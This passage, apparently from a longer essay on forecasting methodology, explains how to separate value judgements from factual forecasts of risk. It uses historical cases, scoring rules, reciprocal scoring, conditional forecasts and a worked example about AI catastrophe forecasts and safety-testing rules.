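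0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 10% = 35%.

If she announces 60% without the condition, she makes the danger sound greater than she believes it is. Giving all three numbers lets others check later whether people responded and judge her by the number that applies.

The excuse that people heeded the warning only partly applies to *The Limits to Growth*. The book advised the world to stop growing, but the world economy is now more than four times as large as in 1972, and the population has more than doubled. Governments did adopt pollution controls and family planning, and the book may have encouraged them, but most of the growth it warned about went ahead.

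Optimistic forecasts can defeat themselves too. After Three Mile Island, a presidential commission concluded that years of safe operation had turned the belief that reactors were safe enough into a conviction, and that this had kept people from taking important precautions. A low accident estimate that makes operators careless raises the probability of an accident. Capacity forecasts can instead help make themselves true, because a utility that expects a thousand reactors to be built may order one itself. The nuclear forecasts were partly plans, and the forecasters had reason to hope that publishing them would help make them true.

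### What two famous cases can prove

People remember these forecasts because they caused loud arguments and some turned out badly wrong, so they are a poor sample of forecasts in general. Suppose 1,000 forecasters have no bias but make errors of ordinary size, half too high and half too low. If historians write about only the ten worst, readers will see only large errors, some hopeful and some gloomy, and will easily find a hope or a fear to explain each one. One pessimistic case and one optimistic case also can't show which kind of error is more common. To build a reference class for AI forecasts, we would need a full list of forecasts made at the time, including the dull ones that came true.

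A wrong forecast doesn't prove bias, since an impartial forecaster in 1970 could have expected electricity use to keep doubling. To attribute the error to values, we need evidence that people with different values would have made a different forecast from the same data. For nuclear capacity, the little evidence we have suggests that values weren't the cause, because critics and enthusiasts of growth used the same forecast. The evidence that values mattered is stronger for technical progress in World3, where two groups with different views of industrial society made opposite assumptions about a question that the data couldn't settle. Even there, the Sussex group may have valued growth because they expected technology to keep improving, rather than expecting improvement because they valued growth.

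## Methods for eliciting forecasts free of values

Once a forecast has failed, it is hard to tell whether values caused the error. It may be easier to keep values out when collecting the forecast. One of the best-known attempts to do this came when a city had to choose a bullet for its police.

### The Denver bullets

In 1974, the Denver Police Department wanted to replace its round-nosed bullets because they too often failed to stop a person from firing back. Its chief recommended a hollow-point bullet. It was supposed to flatten on impact, stop people more effectively and ricochet less. The American Civil Liberties Union and minority groups replied that these were outlawed "dum-dum" bullets, which cause worse injuries. Opponents could point to a draft law, the *Ordinance to Prohibit the use of hollow-pointed ammunition by Denver Police* (1974). Both sides appealed to ballistics experts,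 and public hearings didn't settle the dispute.

The psychologists Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman noticed that people were arguing about which bullet was best without separating what a police bullet should do from what each bullet does. As Dhami and Mumpower (2018), in *Kenneth R. Hammond’s contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*, recount, policymakers had become unqualified ballistics experts, and ballistics experts had become poor policymakers. Hammond and Adelman gave each group its own job:

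1. Policymakers identified what mattered to them: how well a bullet stops someone, how likely it is to cause serious injury, and how likely it is to harm bystanders.
2. Ballistics experts rated the available bullets on each of these.
3. Hammond and Adelman gave the three concerns equal weight and combined the weights with the ratings.

If S, I and B are a bullet's ratings on the three concerns, with higher numbers always better, its overall score is

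w₁S + w₂I + w₃B.

The ratings are factual judgements and the weights are value judgements, so people can dispute either without touching the other.

The bullet that Hammond and Adelman recommended stopped people better than the standard one and was less likely to cause injury or threaten bystanders. It would therefore have scored higher than the standard bullet with any positive weights on these three criteria. The police and the city council both accepted it, and they could do so without agreeing about how much a suspect's injuries matter. The weights mattered only for choosing between the new bullet and other alternatives.

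The list of concerns still involved a value judgement. The experts' ratings for serious injury and for harm to bystanders matched almost perfectly, so weighting all three concerns equally in effect gave two thirds of the weight to one property of the bullet. Someone who cared most about protecting police officers could reasonably have asked to merge those two concerns.

RAND's *The Magnitude and Sources of Disagreement Among Gun Policy Experts* describes a survey in which experts estimated how 15 gun policies would affect 12 outcomes. The researchers examined whether experts favoured different policies because they expected different effects or because they had different objectives. Experts on both sides of the gun debate shared some objectives. A similar survey about AI policy would show how much disagreement would remain if everyone accepted the same forecasts.

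### Paying for honest probabilities

AI forecasters can't test their predictions of catastrophe by experiment. Their audience has to rely on them to report what they believe, so it helps to give them a reason to be honest.

A scoring rule gives a forecaster a penalty that depends on her forecast and on what happens. It is proper if she can expect the smallest penalty by reporting her actual credence. The Brier rule squares the difference between her report q and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If her credence is p, her expected penalty is

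p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

She can't change p(1 − p), so she does best by making (q − p)² zero, which means reporting q = p.

Now suppose she also wants to alarm the public, and that a report of q is worth bq to her. Her expected penalty minus this gain is

(q − p)² + p(1 − p) − bq,

which is smallest when

q = p + b/2.

If her credence is 5% and b is 0.1, she should report 10%. An enthusiast with the same credence who gains just as much from reassuring people should report 0%. They would seem to disagree about AI even though they have the same beliefs about it.

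The exaggeration is just as large when the event is unlikely. With the same b, someone whose credence is 0.1% should report 5.1%, 51 times their credence. The Brier rule does little to prevent this because it barely penalizes small errors. Reporting 1% instead of 0.1% adds less than 0.0001 to the expected penalty.

A penalty ten times as large would reduce the exaggeration from 5 percentage points to half a point. Organisers can therefore pay for honesty, but the payment has to be large compared with what forecasters gain from influencing people. Someone who thinks she is helping to save humanity may care more about that influence than about any prize. Proper scoring also reduces only deliberate exaggeration. If fear has raised a forecaster's credence from 5% to 10%, she will honestly report 10%.

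### When nobody can collect

Nobody can collect a penalty after extinction. The forecaster pays only if humanity survives, so her expected penalty is just (1 − p)q², and she does best by reporting zero whatever she believes. If she also gains bq from sounding the alarm, her best report is

b/(2(1 − p)).

With b = 0.1, this is 5.3% if her credence is 5% and 5.0% if her credence is 0.1%, so we would learn about her motive from her report but almost nothing about her credence.

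To get around the lack of outcomes, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving judgments of existential risk*, recommend also measuring how well forecasters predict one another's judgements. The main method is reciprocal scoring, which Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, developed for questions that nobody can settle. Organisers divide skilled forecasters into independent groups and pay each person according to how closely she predicts the other group's median, which they can do as soon as everyone has answered. If she expects the other group to be careful and honest, her best guess about their median is also her best guess about the truth.

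Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other forecasters' answers, on 1,284 people. Participants forecast ten quantities about four weeks ahead, including COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the weather. The researchers randomly assigned them to compete for $100 prizes for accuracy, to compete for the same prizes by predicting the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, or to enter a lottery in which accuracy didn't matter. The median error was 0.53 standard deviations below the lottery group's average in the accuracy group, 0.52 below it in the reciprocal scoring group and 0.34 below it in the lottery group. Reciprocal scoring worked about as well as scoring against the real outcome, though it did slightly worse on a second measure that covered each person's whole range of forecasts.

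The method has several weaknesses. Karger and colleagues imagine three people who win a prize only if they all give the same answer to a question about how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They could all answer zero without doing any work, and none of them would gain by working harder alone. But if everyone knows that one of them always does the work, the others have to do it too. Friends in opposite groups could also agree on answers in advance, and someone with private information has a reason to ignore it if the other group is unlikely to have it. Large groups reduce this last problem. If each of the 50 people in the other group has an independent 10% chance of finding the information, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

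For AI, the worst problem with reciprocal scoring is that a forecaster who thinks the other group is biased should copy its bias. Karger and colleagues reply that this is unlikely if the others have strong records, but nobody has a record of forecasting extinction. Someone with a credence of 5% would have to report 20% to match the concerned group at the end of the adversarial collaboration, and 0.12% to match the sceptics. Whoever chooses the panel therefore has a large influence on the answer. Reciprocal scoring also doesn't stop deliberate exaggeration. If the penalty is the squared distance from the median, a forecaster who expects a median of m, and who gains bq from the alarm caused by reporting q, should report m + b/2.

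### Wording the question

A fixed definition of catastrophe keeps forecasters from using their own values to decide which outcomes count, although writing the definition still requires value judgments. The participants in the adversarial collaboration all used the same definition, and their forecasts were still far apart at the end, so different ideas of what counts as a catastrophe can't explain most of that gap.

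The question should also be one that evidence could answer either way. Mazur (1981), in *Separating Disputes Over Facts from Disputes Over Values*, imagines someone telling a "science court", a panel of judges for technical disputes, that drinking five gallons of apple juice a year is harmful. Refuting this would require proving that the juice has no harmful effects at all, which is very hard. People who reject the claim that AI "could be dangerous" have the same difficulty. Asking for the probability of a particular event by a particular date avoids this problem, because neither side has to prove that anything is impossible.

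In a conditional forecast, forecasters estimate how likely an event is if governments adopt a policy and how likely it is if they don't. This helps separate beliefs about technology from beliefs about politics, but Karger and colleagues warn that comparing the two estimates can mislead. A forecaster might expect more COVID-19 deaths if a government requires masks, because governments are more likely to require them when many people are dying.

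The same could happen with a pause in AI development. Suppose there is a 20% chance that researchers will find alarming evidence about AI.

| | Chance of a pause | Risk with a pause | Risk without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming evidence | 80% | 10% | 20% |
| No alarming evidence | 5% | 0.5% | 1% |

A pause halves the risk whether or not there has been alarming evidence. But most pauses follow such evidence, so an honest forecaster should put the risk at 8.1% if governments pause and about 2% if they don't. An opponent of pauses could use these figures to argue that a pause quadruples the risk.

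Karger and colleagues propose asking forecasters what would happen if the policy took effect immediately and everything else stayed the same. In the example, the risk would be 2.4% with a pause and 4.8% without one. In 2020, they used such questions to have two teams of a dozen experienced forecasters compare 13 policies for reducing American COVID-19 deaths. They think the resulting recommendations look sensible in hindsight, though nobody can observe how many people would have died under each policy.

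Organisers can also hide which decision a forecast will inform, so that forecasters can't easily change their answers to get the decision they want. This is like not telling pathologists which rats received a chemical, but the method doesn't seem to have been tested directly on AI forecasts. Hiding the purpose completely would be hard, because forecasters already know who would welcome a high p(doom).

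It may be more practical to hide the threshold from forecasters. If a minister will pay for a precaution when the forecast risk is at least 1%, a forecaster who wants the precaution but has a credence of 0.5% could secure it by doubling her number. She wouldn't know how much to exaggerate if the threshold were hidden. Researchers could test whether knowing the threshold affects forecasts by telling half the forecasters that it is 1% and the other half that it is 10%. If answers cluster just above the threshold each group was given, some forecasters are adjusting their answers to influence the decision.

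### Asking about wishes separately

Another approach is to ask people separately what they expect and what they want. *Preparing, conducting, and analyzing Delphi surveys* (Beiderbeck, Frevel and colleagues, 2021) describes a study of how the pandemic would affect European football. In it, 110 experts estimated how probable each of 15 developments was and separately rated how desirable it was from 1 to 5.

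They then checked for desirability bias using Ecken and colleagues' method, which adjusts the probabilities afterwards for the experts' wishes. Beiderbeck and colleagues found this laborious and recommend simply calculating the correlation between desirability and probability, or estimating what the probabilities would be if desirability were the same for everyone.

Suppose experts' probabilities for some technology rise by 4 percentage points with each extra point of desirability. If the panel's average forecast is 60% and its average desirability rating is 4.5, the forecast at a neutral rating of 3 would be

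60% − 1.5 × 4% = 54%.

This correction is right only if wishes caused the difference. If experts came to like the technology because they saw it working, the correction would discard good evidence.

Almost every expert would give extinction the lowest possible desirability rating, so there would be little variation to correlate with their forecasts. Researchers should instead ask about things experts want to different degrees, such as the early arrival of superintelligence or a ban on building it.

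Beiderbeck and colleagues also tried to prevent the bias by showing the experts two arguments for and two against each development and inviting comments in both directions. They didn't compare these experts with others who saw no arguments, so we can't tell how much this helped. Showing experts each other's answers may create new problems. *Biases in future-oriented Delphi studies* (Winkler and Moser, 2016) examines the bandwagon effect, in which people follow the majority, and belief perseverance, in which they stick to their first answer.

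### Using opponents as a check

Asking each side to state the other's case can show whether people reject an argument because they have misunderstood it. Both sides did this well in the adversarial collaboration, but their forecasts hardly converged. Someone can describe an argument perfectly and still have a motive for rejecting it, which this exercise would not detect.

Short-range cruxes have the advantage of being resolved while people can still be paid for correct forecasts. To show how informative the better cruxes were, Rosenberg and colleagues give two examples, each with a 20% chance of a "yes".

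| | Original probability of catastrophe | After a "yes" | After a "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned participant | 25% | 6.2% | 29.7% |
| Sceptic, with a different crux | 1% | 3.37% | 0.41% |

The probabilities after each answer must average out to the original one. For the concerned participant,

0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%.

A forecaster can give her probability of catastrophe overall and also conditional on each possible answer to a relevant question. The conditional figures, weighted by how likely she thinks each answer is, should average to the overall one. If they don't, at least one of the figures isn't her credence. Stating the conditional forecasts in advance also makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result. For example, a sceptic who puts the risk at 1% might say that a "yes" would raise her estimate. If the answer turns out to be "yes" and she still says 1%, she should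 be able to name other evidence that lowered her estimate again. If she can't, she may be protecting a conclusion.

Still, cruxes of this size are only 5–10% as informative as learning for certain whether AI will cause the catastrophe. Some of the most popular topics in the AI debate, including AI's near-term economic effects, weren't strong cruxes. The two groups' best cruxes also tended to differ, so an answer that changed one group's forecasts might not change the other's. The concerned group's best cruxes were mostly about alignment, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems seeking power.

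Adversarial collaboration combines most of these techniques, but so far it has been more useful for identifying disagreements than for resolving them. In future projects, researchers could learn more about the role of values by asking participants, before any discussion, how bad they think various outcomes would be and how much they want AI's benefits.

### An elicitation from start to finish

Suppose a government is considering a rule that would require independent safety tests before a company can release a powerful AI model.

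The organisers first define the event: before 2037, AI systems acting against their operators' instructions kill at least a million people. They also name a body to decide borderline cases.

The organisers then ask a panel of forecasters for two probabilities, one if the rule takes effect immediately and one if it doesn't, all else being equal. The median is 2% with the rule and 3% without it, a forecast reduction of one percentage point. The organisers don't ask these forecasters whether they support the rule.

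Economists estimate the losses the rule would cause, including any delay to new medicines. A random sample of citizens, who haven't seen the forecasts, then compare the catastrophe with these losses and say how many times as bad it would be. If the answer is V, the rule is worth adopting when it reduces the probability of the catastrophe by more than 1/V.

| How many times as bad as the cost | Smallest reduction that justifies the rule | If the rule reduces risk by 1 point | If it reduces risk by 0.3 points |
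|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 points | Reject | Reject |
| 200 | 0.5 points | Adopt | Reject |
| 500 | 0.2 points | Adopt | Adopt |

If the citizens' median answer is 200, the government should adopt the rule. A legislator who disagrees can now say why. She may think the catastrophe is only 50 times as bad as the cost, or she may accept the 200 but think the tests would reduce the risk by only 0.3 points. More evidence about safety tests could settle the second disagreement but not the first.

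The organisers should also check whether the stakes have affected the forecasts. They could recruit 100 more forecasters, give them all the same evidence, and tell a random half that citizens consider the catastrophe 50 times as bad as the rule's cost, and the other half that citizens consider it 500 times as bad. How bad citizens think a catastrophe would be is hardly evidence of its probability, so the two halves should give similar forecasts. If the first half's average is 3% and the second's is 7%, the stakes have probably affected the forecasts, and the government should rely on forecasters who heard neither figure.

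A small influence of values on forecasts would be hard to detect. If individual forecasts have a standard deviation of 6 percentage points, two groups of 50 could easily differ by 2 points by chance. The test also varies only what forecasters hear about other people's values. A forecaster who has feared AI for years will have that fear in either group, so the test can't measure its effect.

### What no technique removes

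The organisers' definition still depends on values, since someone who cares more about political freedom than about survival would have chosen a different event.

Averaging and reciprocal scoring also fail to remove a bias that everyone on a panel shares. Suppose 100 forecasters all overestimate a risk by 3 percentage points because they share a fear, and each also makes an independent error of about 6 points in either direction. Averaging their answers reduces the independent error to about 0.6 points but leaves the shared 3 points. The average will look precise, and reciprocal scoring will reward people for predicting it. Recruiting people with different hopes and fears can reveal that at least one group is wrong, but not which one.

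Scoring the groups' forecasts of past events would normally show which group to trust. Forecasts of extinction can't be scored this way because no one would be left to score them, and a group that forecasts AI progress well may not forecast catastrophe well.

Separating the jobs also assumes that people can identify their values and leave those judgments to someone else. A forecaster can easily let the citizens decide how much a human life is worth, but she will find it much harder to identify every value that affected which papers she read, which experts she trusted and when she decided she had thought about the question long enough.
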